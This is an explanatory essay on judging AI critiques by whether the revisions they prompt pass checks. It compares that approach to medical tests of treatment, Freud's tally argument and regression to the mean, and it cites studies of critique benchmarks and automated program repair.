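# Judging AI critiques by whether the resulting fix works

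## How a critique is scored by the fix it produces

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with an answer, and may suggest how to fix it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now critique their own answers and those of other models. Developers use these critiques to improve answers, train better models, and help people check work that they could not easily check alone. These uses all require a way to tell a good critique from a bad one.

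One common method scores a critique by whether the revision it leads to is correct. A model gives an answer, and a critic, which may be a model or a person, writes a critique of it. A reviser, which may be the same model as the critic, then uses the critique to rewrite the answer. For a mathematics problem, the new answer is usually checked against a reference answer. For a program, it is checked with tests that pair inputs with the expected outputs. If the revision passes, the critique counts as good. A critique kept or rewarded for this reason is called an outcome-validated critique. It is difficult to tell when its success shows that it found the real error.

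### A wrong critique with a working fix

Suppose someone asks a model for a short Python program that returns the largest number in a list, and gets this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for i in range(1, len(numbers) - 1):
        if numbers[i] > best:
            best = numbers[i]
    return best
```

Python counts positions in a list from 0, and a `range` already stops one short of its upper limit. The extra `- 1` on line 3 therefore ends the loop one position early, so the program never checks the last number. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. Given the list 3, 5, 9, the program returns 5. Given 7, 2, 4, it returns 7, which is right only because the largest number isn't last.

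The critic says that line 4 uses `>` where it needs `>=`, so the program skips any number equal to the current best. It advises the programmer to change `>` to `>=`. The claim about line 4 is the diagnosis, the part of a critique that states where the error is and why it is an error. The advice to change the sign is the remedy. The diagnosis is false, because a tie cannot change which number is the largest. A programmer who made only the suggested change would still get 5 from the list 3, 5, 9.

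The reviser, however, writes the whole function out again:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n >= best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The new loop goes through the numbers directly instead of by position, so replacing the old line 3 removed the error. The program now passes its tests, and the critique gets credit for the fix.

People can read three different claims into that pass. The first is that the critique was useful, meaning it made the reviser more likely to succeed. The second is that it correctly located the error, and the third is that it correctly explained the error. In the example, the critique got both the location and the explanation wrong. The pass doesn't show whether the critique was useful, because a reviser asked only to try again might have written the same new loop.

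A critique can also identify the right line for the wrong reason. For example, the critic might have blamed line 3 for starting the loop at 1 and so missing the first number. That reason is wrong, because `best` already holds the first number before the loop begins. But a reviser trying to cover the whole list will probably write `range(len(numbers))`, which also fixes the actual bug at the end of the loop.

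A higher-quality critique can fail to produce a better revision. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compared larger and smaller critics on writing tasks. A judge model graded each critique without seeing the revision, and a separate score measured how much the revised text improved. The larger critics consistently earned higher grades, but their critiques did not reliably lead to larger improvements.

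### Why researchers turned to the fix

A critique has no answer key, because two careful readers may object to different steps of the same proof, in different words, and both be right. Grading a critique on its content takes someone who understands the answer well, which is slow and expensive. But a computer can check thousands of revised sums or programs against an answer key.

Earlier benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) tried to get around the missing key in other ways. *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) collected about 3,800 model answers from 15 datasets and asked critics whether each was right or wrong. This is verdict matching, where a critic does well if its verdict agrees with the truth. The score, F1, combines the share of the critic's "wrong" verdicts that were justified with the share of wrong answers that it caught. Random guessing scores 50.80 out of 100. *CRITICBENCH*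 also had models correct the answers, but scored that as a separate ability. Verdict matching doesn't check the reasons behind a verdict, so the critique of line 4 would do well because it calls the program wrong and the program is wrong.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, came closer to judging the reasons a critique gives. GPT-4 drafted critiques, human experts reviewed and revised them, and GPT-4 then used them as references when grading new critiques from 1 to 10. The correlation between GPT-4's judgements of critiques and human ones was 66 on a scale of 100 with the references and 47 without them. However, someone has to prepare a reference critique for every answer.

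A result in the same work gives some support for scoring a critique by its fix. Llama2-70B-Chat revised mathematics and coding answers using feedback from three sources. With critiques whose average grades were 2.24, 7.53 and 8.00, it got 5.3%, 12.5% and 42.3% of the revisions right, respectively. The best feedback came from the human-edited references, whose drafter had seen the correct answers, which may explain part of the last jump. Better critiques led to better fixes, but scoring by the fix requires that a good fix indicate a good critique, which this result does not establish.

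### RealCritic

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest statement of the method in *RealCritic*, a January 2025 paper that proposed measuring a critique by the correction that follows it. They first tested verdict matching. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write critiques with verdicts for 100 competition mathematics problems from the earlier benchmark, and graduate students in technical subjects judged whether each critique was good.

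| Critic's verdict | Low-quality critique | High-quality critique | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 26.0% | 55.3% | 81.3% |
| Wrong | 4.1% | 14.6% | 18.7% |
| Either | 30.1% | 69.9% | 100% |

Of all critiques, 26.0% had the right verdict but were of low quality, which is nearly a third of the critiques that would pass under verdict matching. Some of them rightly called an answer wrong but missed the true error, and others rightly called an answer correct but objected to a sound step. The 14.6% in the table deserves less weight because, under the students' instructions, a critique with a wrong verdict was of low quality only if its analysis contradicted that verdict. A critique that approved a bad answer from start to finish was therefore counted as high quality.

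The score that Tang and colleagues put in place of verdict matching is, in shorter notation than theirs,

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\left[\mathbb{I}(r)\right], \qquad (c, r) \sim M(x, s, p)$$

Here *x* is a question from the collection *ρ*, *s* is an existing answer to it, and *p* is the instruction to criticise and correct. The model *M* produces a critique *c* and a correction *r*. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the correction reaches the right final answer and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 averages this over questions, which gives the share that end with a right answer.

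The critique appears only on the right-hand side, as part of what the model must write, and its text affects the score only through the correction. The same model writes both in a single response, so no separate reviser has to work from the critique. A model that can solve the problem by itself can therefore blame the wrong step, produce the right answer anyway, and get full marks. The instructions ask for the number of the first wrong step, but that number isn't used in the score.

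In one example from the paper, the loop works as intended. The model has to calculate how many lawns three people mow together in two hours if Dennis and Edward each take 48 minutes per lawn and Shawn takes 24. Its first answer was 9, because it rounded down Dennis's and Edward's half-finished lawns. The critique identified the rounding as the mistake, since the three share the work, and the model corrected its answer to 10. The critique would have received the same score if it had faulted a different step and the model had still reached 10.

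Tang and colleagues knew that a model might bypass the critique and solve the problem from scratch. They tuned the instructions to discourage this and designed a post-check in which a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, checks whether the critic solved the problem before writing its critique, or found errors but wrote its own solution instead of correcting them. Expert annotators reviewed 100 sampled critiques and found that 98% followed the required procedure, and the team decided not to make the post-check mandatory. This result is some evidence that the models wrote things in the right order, but much weaker evidence that their diagnoses were true. The critique of line 4 would probably count as compliant, since it comes before the revision and the revision follows its advice.

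The benchmark has 2,093 items from eight tasks. Five are open-ended mathematics tasks, ranging from school to olympiad level: GSM8K, MATH, College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The other three, ARC-Challenge, GPQA-diamond and MMLU-STEM, are multiple-choice tasks on science and technical subjects. About half of the existing answers are right, so a model that approved every answer would score about 50%.

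The model scores are now out of date. When criticising other models' answers, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 65.6% and GPT-4o 55.1%. GPT-4o scored only 30.5% on GPQA-diamond, which means it made more right answers wrong than it corrected wrong ones. When the six models criticised and corrected their own answers, only o1-mini became more accurate on average.

The practice continued after those models fell out of use. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests critiques by the revisions they lead to, but it has separate models do the revising and also compares the critiques directly with references.

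### How often the fix and the diagnosis agree

The graduate students sorted critiques by verdict, and nobody sorted them by whether the correction worked. The study therefore shows that verdict matching lets many bad critiques through, but it doesn't show whether scoring by the fix would let through fewer. Research on automated program repair comes closer to answering that question, because the model often writes an explanation of the bug along with a patch, and people can grade both.

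Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Studying and Understanding the Effectiveness and Failures of Conversational LLM-Based Repair*, judged both the analysis and the patch in 249 repairs by GPT-3.5. They checked whether each analysis identified the faulty lines, gave the reason for the error, and explained how the error caused the failure. In their table, 35 of 66 fully correct analyses came with a correct patch (their text says 25), compared with 3 of 53 partly correct analyses and 1 of 130 wrong ones. Of the 39 correct patches, 35 came with a fully correct analysis. This supports scoring a critique by its fix, but the check was unusually strict, since people compared every patch with the developer's own.

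The link is weaker when tests are the only check. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, gave 832 Java bugs to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, the models had to patch the program and write new tests that would expose the bug. Models whose patches passed the developers' tests wrote better tests on average. Even so, between 45.7% and 67.7% of the new tests that accompanied passing patches were invalid, depending on the model, some for simple reasons such as failing to compile.

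*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case much like the running example. A Java function returned a stored piece of text without first checking that it existed. The repair system ThinkRepair objected to returning the text at all, although returning it was correct. Its patch was also wrong, but passed every available test because the tests didn't cover enough to reveal the error. Across three repair systems, all built on older models, 69.3% of 1,756 explanations were incorrect.

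Current models do far better on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review small Python and Java functions. When they rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted defect, according to judge models, and 93.1% of their fixes passed. But they also rejected some programs labelled correct, and 335 of the 406 fixes for those (83%) passed too. A fix was therefore almost as likely to pass after a mistaken complaint as after a sound one. (A few of those complaints may have been fair, since Farrag later found real defects in 79 programs that had survived an audit of the labels.) Where tests exist, running them on the original program first would avoid crediting mistaken complaints in this way.

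Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that are hard for the supervisor. Critiques are attractive for this because one alleged flaw is easier to examine than a whole proof or codebase. But an overseer without an answer key can't check whether the revision is correct, so the decision to rely on the work depends on the diagnosis being right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) require less of a critic, only that it nudge a stronger model in a direction that does not mislead. They select critiques for training by whether the revision is correct, but warn that this alone may keep ones that are "vague, irrelevant, or not actually responsible for the improvement", so they also check the critique itself. The warning matters more once developers reward critics for fixes that worked.

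Physicians face the same problem when they infer a diagnosis from a patient's response to treatment, a practice known as the test of treatment. The patient can recover even if the diagnosis is wrong, because of time, a placebo or a drug that helps many conditions. The strength of recovery as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable recovery is if the diagnosis is right than if it is wrong.

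## What a successful treatment says about a diagnosis

When a patient has narrowed airways and nobody knows whether the narrowing is reversible, a doctor can prescribe steroids for a while as a test. If the patient's breathing improves enough, that is evidence that the narrowing is reversible. The older name for this practice is diagnosis *ex juvantibus*, Latin for "from that which helps".

In *Diagnosis using “test of treatment”* (2009), Glasziou, Rose and colleagues recommend using a patient's response to treatment to test a diagnosis when that diagnosis is highly probable but not certain, the available treatment works for most patients with the condition, and doctors can measure a result within a short time. They find this more useful for chronic or recurrent conditions than for acute ones, presumably because an acute illness often ends before doctors can tell whether the treatment ended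 it.

Scoring a critique by its fix easily meets the condition about measurement, since a computer can run tests in seconds, but it often fails the condition about the diagnosis. Most of the explanations that Nguyen Tung and colleagues graded were incorrect, so someone who knew only that an explanation came from one of those program-repair systems should have expected it to be wrong.

A test of treatment can mislead in both directions. A false positive occurs when a patient recovers despite a wrong diagnosis, whether from time or a placebo. A patient with the right diagnosis may also fail to improve, a false negative, because the dose was too small, the course was too short, or the illness resists a drug that helps most other patients. Glasziou and colleagues therefore want doctors to judge the response more strictly than they would if they were sure of the diagnosis. Doctors can measure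 the symptoms several times before treating, use objective measurements, or withdraw the treatment and reintroduce it.

### How far a success should move the odds

How much a recovery should count as evidence for the diagnosis depends on *a*, the chance that the fix works if the diagnosis is right, and *b*, the chance that it works if the diagnosis is wrong. Let *p* be the prior, the probability, before anyone tries the fix, that the diagnosis is right.

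Over many cases, a share *pa* will have a right diagnosis and a working fix, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* will have a wrong diagnosis and a working fix. Among the successes, the ratio of right diagnoses to wrong ones is therefore *pa* to (1 − *p*)*b*. That ratio is the odds that the diagnosis is right, given a success:

$$\text{odds after a success} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

The same count for the failures gives

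$$\text{odds after a failure} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The second fraction in each line is the likelihood ratio. Doctors call *a* the sensitivity of the test and 1 − *b* its specificity.

If a treatment works for 95% of patients with the right diagnosis and also for 95% of patients with the wrong one, *a*/*b* is 1 and a recovery doesn't change the odds that the diagnosis is right. A high success rate alone is therefore not evidence for the diagnosis.

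In gastro-oesophageal reflux disease (GERD), stomach acid rises into the gullet, typically causing heartburn. Doctors often test for it by prescribing a short course of proton pump inhibitors (PPIs), which reduce the acid, and seeing whether the symptoms go. Glasziou and colleagues give figures from five randomised trials that compared patients' responses with 24-hour monitoring of acidity. The average sensitivity was 78% and the average specificity 54%, so *a* is 0.78 and *b* is 0.46.

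A success multiplies the odds of reflux by 0.78/0.46, or about 1.7. A failure multiplies them by 0.22/0.54, or about 0.41. Failure is the stronger evidence here, because multiplying by 0.41 is the same as dividing by about 2.5. If 400 of 1,000 patients have reflux, a prior of 40%, the drug will help 312 of them and 276 of the other 600. Of the 588 patients who improve, 53% have reflux, so a doctor who took every improvement as proof of reflux would be wrong almost half the time. Of the 412 who don't improve, 88 have reflux, or 21%.

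Other studies of the same drugs give very different values of *b*. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Proton Pump Inhibitor Test in Gastroesophageal Reflux Disease* (2023) pooled 19 studies with 1,691 patients. Sensitivity was 79% both in patients with typical reflux symptoms and in patients with chest pain that did not come from the heart. But specificity was 45% in the first group and 79% in the second, so recovery is much stronger evidence of reflux disease in the patients with chest pain.

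*Emerging dilemmas in the diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease* describes the Diamond study, in which 308 patients took a PPI for two weeks. Treatment counted as successful if the patient's main symptom was absent for the last three days. It succeeded in 69% of the patients who met the physical criteria for reflux and in 51% of those who did not.

The highest value of *a* comes with the weakest evidence. EE+ POEM Archive's *A PPI test does not improve diagnosis of GERD* (2026) summarises a study in which 70% of the patients had reflux and the test had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 26%. These figures imply that about 86% of the patients improved on the drug. Yet improvement raised the probability of reflux only from 70% to 75%.

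| Patients | *a* | *b* | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure multiplies the odds by | A 40% prior after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected reflux, five trials | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1.70 | 0.41 | 53% |
| Typical reflux symptoms, pooled in 2023 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 1.44 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Chest pain not from the heart, pooled in 2023 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 3.76 | 0.27 | 71% |
| Diamond study | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 47% |
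| Study with 70% reflux | 0.91 | 0.74 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 45% |

*Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus* reviews a test for a disorder of the fluid in the brain. It describes likelihood ratios as largely independent of how common a disease is, and therefore usable by doctors in different settings. The reflux figures suggest some caution about this, because whether misdiagnosed patients improve depends on what they have instead, which differs from one clinic to another. For critiques, *b* will differ between revisers and between kinds of problem, so a value measured on school mathematics may be a poor guide to the value for large programs.

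Measuring *a* and *b* also requires an independent check on whether the diagnosis was right. For reflux this is usually acid monitoring, which is imperfect too. *Emerging dilemmas* points out that acid monitoring, symptoms and response to the drug identify only partly overlapping groups of patients, so some patients counted as false positives may have had reflux that a day's monitoring missed. Glasziou and colleagues report that nobody has measured the accuracy of most tests of treatment. A developer who records only whether revisions pass doesn't know the accuracy of that test either, because the overall pass rate combines *a* and *b*.

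Doctors still have reasons to use the drug test. *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for gastroesophageal reflux disease 2021* calls it pragmatic because it is cheap and not very invasive, and considers it useful for typical symptoms or chest pain but of limited value for symptoms outside the esophagus. A patient who feels better also has most of what they came for, whatever the cause was. Similarly, someone who only needs a working program can reasonably be satisfied with a critique whose fix works, whatever caused the bug.

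### The calculation for a critique

In the example program, which should return the largest number in a list, the critic blamed the `>` sign on line 4, but the real fault was the range on line 3. Someone who sees only the critique and the passing revision has to judge how likely the critic is to have been right. Here *a* is the chance that the revision passes when the critic has named the true fault, and *b* is the chance that it passes when the critic has named a false one.

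The function is very short, and this reviser rewrites all of it. A capable model writes a correct loop nearly every time, whatever anyone has told it about line 4. Plausible but invented values are *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.90. A pass then multiplies the odds by 1.06, raising a prior of 40% to 41%. A failure would halve the odds, lowering the probability to 25%, so almost all the evidence the revision could provide about the critique would come from the rare failures.

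With the same critic and program, a pass is stronger evidence for the diagnosis if the reviser may change only what the critique tells it to change. Replacing `>` with `>=` then leaves the error in place, so a false diagnosis seldom leads to a pass unless the tests are poor. If the chance of a pass after a false diagnosis (*b*) falls to 0.05 and the chance after a correct one (*a*) stays at 0.95, a pass multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is correct by 19, raising its probability from 40% to 93%.

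Real figures vary at least as much. In the GPT-3.5 repairs that Chen and colleagues graded, *a* was 53% and *b* about 2%, counting only fully correct analyses as right. A correct patch therefore multiplied the odds of a correct analysis by about 24, raising the probability from 27% to 90%. For Farrag's more recent models, pass rates after sound and mistaken complaints were so close that the likelihood ratio was only 1.13.

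So the weaker model's successes were much better evidence about its diagnoses than the stronger models' successes. This is partly because Chen and colleagues used a stricter check. The programs that drew mistaken complaints in Farrag's study also had no known bug, so any harmless rewrite would pass. Reviser skill probably matters too. As revisers improve, they can produce working fixes despite more of the bad critiques, and *b* rises towards *a*.

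### Freud's Tally Argument

If *b* is 0, one success makes the diagnosis certain, for any prior above 0 and however small *a* is. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum attributed an argument of this form to Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. Von Eckardt (1983) sets out Grünbaum's reconstruction in *Adolf Grünbaum*.

A psychoanalyst offers the patient interpretations of the unconscious causes of a neurosis, such as repressed wishes. The patient may come to agree with them, but this is weak evidence, because the analyst may have planted the ideas. Freud raised this objection against himself in lectures published in 1917. He answered that a doctor can easily persuade a patient of a mistaken theory, but that this affects only the patient's beliefs and leaves the illness as it was. The patient's conflicts will be resolved only if the ideas that the doctor supplies "tally with what is real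 in him". Grünbaum named the argument after this phrase. It has three premises:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of the neurosis.
2. A patient cannot overcome the neurosis without that correct insight.
3. This patient's analysis succeeded.

It follows that the analyst's interpretations were correct. Grünbaum accepts that the argument is logically valid but attacks its first two premises, which he calls the necessary condition thesis. The first premise rules out the possibility that the patient reached the truth by some other route while the analyst was saying something false. The second rules out a cure without insight.

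Both premises fail for the program. The reviser could have found the faulty range without the critic, so the insight need not have come from the critique. It may not have needed insight at all, because it could have written the usual loop by default and removed the error without detecting it.

People who build repair systems are still tempted to make this assumption. *EXPEREPAIR* (2025) describes a system that learns from its past repairs. Its designers wanted it to remember where earlier bugs had been, but they recognised that a patch's success or failure does not reliably show whether the system had found the right place. They considered having it remember only the locations from successful repairs, on the assumption that a correct patch implies a correct location, which sets *b* to 0. They objected that this would preserve too narrow a set of cases. Their objection concerns *a*, because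 the system would discard every correct location whose patch had failed.

Grünbaum's first objection is that neuroses sometimes go away without treatment, as Freud conceded. The second is that other therapies also succeed. Either fact alone makes the necessary condition thesis false, and Grünbaum reviewed the studies and found strong evidence for both.

The placebo objection would apply even if more patients recovered with analysis than without it. Grünbaum divides a treatment into characteristic parts, which produce the cure according to the theory behind the treatment, and incidental parts. For psychoanalysis, the characteristic part is insight, and the incidental parts include the patient's hope and a doctor's attention. He calls a treatment an inadvertent placebo if none of its characteristic parts helps but therapist and patient both believe that they do. The studies he relied on, mostly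 from the 1970s, found that many kinds of psychotherapy were better than no treatment for many disorders. They found either no difference between the kinds or an advantage for behavioural therapy. This is roughly what one would expect if the incidental parts, which the therapies share, produced much of the benefit.

In 1893, Freud and his colleague Josef Breuer had tried to rule out suggestion as the explanation. They reported that each hysterical symptom disappeared when the patient recalled the event that had provoked it, along with the emotion. They argued that suggestion would have removed all the symptoms at once, whereas they went one at a time. Checking whether each remedy acts only on its own target is a sensible kind of test. But Grünbaum replies that the doctor visibly concentrated on one memory for each symptom, so the patient could have come to expect exactly that pattern. Freud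 later found that even brilliant results could vanish if his personal relationship with the patient became disturbed.

Cured patients also can't settle the matter by reporting what helped them. Grünbaum cites work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people asked to explain their responses usually draw on theories from their culture. A patient who has spent years in analysis already has psychoanalytic theory to draw on.

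### What defenders of psychoanalysis reply

Some replies dispute that Freud needed so strong a premise. *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (1990) argues that logic does not commit him to a view as extreme as the one Grünbaum attributes to him, and that Grünbaum's account is historically inaccurate. Whatever Freud believed, a defender can give up *b* = 0 and claim only that *b* is well below *a*. Spontaneous recovery then no longer refutes the argument, but its rate has to be measured, and each cure is modest evidence instead of proof.

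The weaker claim still needs quantitative evidence. Grünbaum (1986) argued in *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* that analysts had not yet met the placebo challenge. He held that any evidence for their main doctrines would have to come from well-designed studies outside the consulting room, most of which nobody had attempted.

In a 1994 exchange with Grünbaum in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended psychoanalysis without relying on cures. He argued that people constantly explain one another's behaviour by finding the beliefs and desires that make sense of it, that everyday life repeatedly confirms this method, and that psychoanalysis extends it to unconscious thoughts. His example was an elderly man who fell asleep whenever the radio gave stock market reports. A psychiatrist suggested that this expressed difficult feelings about the man's father,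 and the man then remembered his father telling him, more than fifty years earlier, to listen to such reports. Nagel thought the memory fitted the symptom like a piece of a jigsaw puzzle, though he did not know whether the symptom ever stopped.

Grünbaum answered that the man might have been bored, and that the psychiatrist might have put the idea into his head. He also asked whose intuition should decide when rival schools of psychoanalysis offer incompatible explanations, each of which makes sense to that school's followers. False explanations can also fit the story, so a good fit has its own *b*.

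Nagel's approach amounts to judging the diagnosis by its content, without waiting for the fix. Grünbaum's worry about it seems right for a long-forgotten childhood, where almost nothing can contradict a good story, but much weaker for a short program. Anyone can trace the list 3, 5, 9 through the loop by hand and see that the last number never reaches line 4, which refutes the critic directly. This is much harder for large programs and long proofs, which makes it tempting to rely on the fix.

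### A false critique can cause a real fix

*Psychoanalysis, Science and Grunbaum* (1991) states two separate objections from Grünbaum. The first is that the recovery was a placebo effect and not a result of the therapy. The second is that even if the therapy worked, its success would not show that repressed memories had caused the illness. Greenwood's *Freud's ‘Tally’ Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy* (1996) likewise complains that studies of psychotherapy too often neglect the difference between testing whether a therapy works and testing the theory of why it works.

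The standard illustration is aspirin. Lacasse and Leo (2005) point out in *Serotonin and Depression* that aspirin's ability to cure headaches does not prove that headaches come from low levels of aspirin in the brain. Even a careful placebo comparison would not expose this mistaken diagnosis, because the aspirin does cause the recovery.

Lacasse and Leo criticized the advertising of a class of antidepressants called SSRIs, which raise the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Advertisements said that the drugs corrected a serotonin shortage, and people cited the drugs' success as support for the shortage theory. Lacasse and Leo replied that two drugs with little effect on serotonin had worked as well as SSRIs in trials. American regulators had also approved SSRIs for eight psychiatric diagnoses, and one shortage seems unlikely to cause all eight. These objections would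 apply even if every patient who took an SSRI recovered because of it.

Whether a critique caused the fix depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reviser corrects the program 90% of the time after reading the complaint about line 4, but only 30% of the time when asked to try again without it. The critique is then responsible for most of the fixes, perhaps because it led the reviser to rewrite the whole loop. A developer who wants better programs should keep using it. But the critique is still false, and someone who relied on it to understand the program would learn the wrong lesson about `>` and `>=`.

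A critique that correctly points out a faulty range makes no difference if the reviser would have found it anyway.

*Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) gives a small example of a wrong fault location that leads directly to a fix. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in tool that checks programs against a formal statement of what they should do. The example program has two steps, `s:=1+2` and then `s:=s+1`. The first step should have been `s:=1+1`, so the program ends with 4 instead of 3. The fault-finding method can flag only the second step. A model told to repair that step can write `s:=s`, and the program then ends with 3.

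If nothing else uses the value between the two steps, only the final value matters, and the second step can fairly be considered as much at fault as the first. But if another part of the program reads `s` after the first step, it will get 3 instead of 2, and the repair will have hidden the error without removing it. In the same work, 95% of successful repairs changed a line that the method had marked as suspicious, but the list of suspicious lines included the original buggy line in only 90% of the programs. The first figure measures how often successful repairs used a suggested location, and only the second measures how often the suggestions were right.

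The distinction also limits what a comparison without the critique can measure. The quantity *b* includes both fixes that would have happened anyway and fixes that a false critique caused. Having the reviser try again without the critique shows roughly how often the first kind occurs, but not the second.

### Where *b* comes from, and why *a* falls below 1

A fix can work after a wrong diagnosis for several reasons:

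- The reviser would have got the answer right on a fresh attempt. This is spontaneous recovery.
- Any feedback at all would have prompted the reviser to look again more carefully, as a placebo might.
- The remedy is nonspecific. Advice to rewrite a loop more simply will repair many different faults in it.
- The reviser reads the critique, finds the true error by itself and corrects that instead.
- A change in the wrong place cancels out the error, as in the two-step Dafny program.
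- The check passes a bad fix. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) sorted repairs that went wrong by cause, and in 24% of them the patch passed every test but was still incorrect.

A fix can also fail after a correct diagnosis:

- The critique names the error but gives no usable remedy, or the reviser gets too few attempts. These resemble a dose that is too small or a course that is too short.
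- The reviser cannot carry out the repair. In *RGFL* (2026), a study of automated program repair, 21 patches failed even though the system had found the right file, the right part of it and the right line.
- The reviser lacks information that the fix requires, such as the name of a method elsewhere in the code. This accounted for 20% of the cases in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*.
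- The answer contains a second error that the critique doesn't mention, so that correcting the first is not enough to pass.
- The check rejects a good fix, for example because the reference answer is wrong.

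## Errors that a retry, or any feedback at all, would have fixed

In many poorer countries, doctors use a trial of antibiotics to rule out tuberculosis. When a patient has had a cough for weeks but the laboratory finds no tuberculosis bacteria in the sputum, the patient may still have the disease. The doctor prescribes an ordinary antibiotic that has almost no effect on tuberculosis. If the patient improves, the doctor concludes that another infection caused the cough. If not, the doctor considers treating for tuberculosis.

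*Utility of broad-spectrum antibiotics for diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis in adults* (Divala, Fielding and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doctors prescribe at least 26.5 million courses of antibiotics a year in this way. It pooled eight studies with 2,786 participants. About 67% of the patients with tuberculosis failed to improve, as the test requires, and about 73% of those without it improved. But the studies were observational, so they couldn't show how many patients would have improved without an antibiotic.

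### Patients who would have improved anyway

*Trial-of-antibiotics to assist tuberculosis diagnosis* (Divala, Corbett and colleagues, 2023) reports ACT-TB, a randomised trial in Malawi. The trial enrolled 1,583 adults in Blantyre who had been unwell with a cough for at least two weeks. One group got no immediate antibiotic, a second took azithromycin for three days, and a third took amoxicillin for five. On day 8, staff asked the patients whether their illness had worsened, stayed the same or improved.

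| Group | Improved, no tuberculosis found | Improved, tuberculosis confirmed | Improvement multiplies the odds of no tuberculosis by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No immediate antibiotic | 310 of 392 (79.1%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) | 1.06 |
| Azithromycin | 340 of 383 (88.8%) | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 0.99 |
| Amoxicillin | 346 of 387 (89.4%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) | 1.17 |

Among the patients without tuberculosis, 89.4% of those given amoxicillin got better. Judging by the group without antibiotics, almost nine in ten of these improvements (about 79 of the 89 percentage points) were spontaneous recoveries. Someone who saw only the amoxicillin group might well credit the drug.

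The remaining nine or ten points are harder to interpret. The trial was open-label, so patients knew whether they had received a drug, and they reported the outcome themselves. The difference therefore combines the antibiotics' effect on bacteria with patients' expectations, and perhaps with some reluctance to tell a clinic that its treatment had failed. A placebo group would have helped to separate these effects.

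In the group without study antibiotics, 62 of 530 patients got antibiotics elsewhere. When Divala and colleagues left out patients who had taken outside antibiotics or missed tablets, the gap between the groups became slightly smaller, not larger as would be expected if outside antibiotics had hidden part of the drugs' benefit. In the group without study antibiotics, this removed 56 patients who did not have tuberculosis, only 28 of whom had improved. Presumably people who weren't getting better went looking for medicine.

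The strongest evidence against the practice is the trial's sensitivity, the share of tuberculosis patients who failed to improve, which was 25.6% without antibiotics, 10.7% with azithromycin and 23.3% with amoxicillin. Most patients with confirmed tuberculosis reported feeling better within a week, though the drugs hardly act on their disease. With the two antibiotic groups combined, improvement multiplies the odds of being free of tuberculosis by about 1.08, compared with 1.06 for improvement without a drug, so a doctor would have learned about as much by waiting a week. These ratios are rough because they include only 97 tuberculosis patients.

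### Why a failed answer often passes the next time

*Not just spontaneous remission*, a study of patients who improve before their psychotherapy begins, separates causes that depend on the passing of time from immediate ones such as statistical artefacts. Only immediate causes can explain an improvement when a model is simply asked again, because an answer stored in a file doesn't get better with time as a chest infection does. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next.

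The main artefact is regression to the mean. Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, describe how it arises in medicine. People tend to see a doctor, and to enter trials, when their symptoms are at their worst, so the symptoms will probably be milder at the next measurement even if the illness itself has not changed.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems every time it tries, and its first attempts leave 300 wrong answers. A developer sends only these 300 to a critic, which writes worthless critiques. The reviser ignores the critiques and solves each problem from scratch, and about 210 of the new answers pass. Accuracy on these 300 problems rises from 0% to 70%, and about 210 worthless critiques are counted as good because the revised answers were correct.

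The model itself is no better than before. If the reviser had also redone the 700 answers that were right, it would have got about 210 of them wrong, and the total would still be 700. The gains and losses match because, if *p* is the chance of solving a problem on one attempt, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is *p*(1 − *p*), the same as the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one.

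More attempts give more chances of success. If *k* attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

$$\text{chance that at least one of } k \text{ attempts passes} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a reviser has a 30% chance of fixing an error on each independent attempt, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83% of the time. A developer who allows the reviser several rounds and counts any pass as a success therefore gets a higher success rate even if the critiques contain no useful information.

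It is tempting to put a model's average accuracy into this formula, but that gives too high an answer when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has a 90% chance on 500 of the problems and a 50% chance on the other 500. Its average is still 70%, and its first attempts still leave 300 failures, but 250 of them are now hard problems and only 50 are easy ones. A second attempt solves about 125 of the hard ones and 45 of the easy ones, which is 57% of the failures instead of 70%. If *m* is the average of *p* over all problems and *v* is its variance, a measure of how widely the problems differ, then

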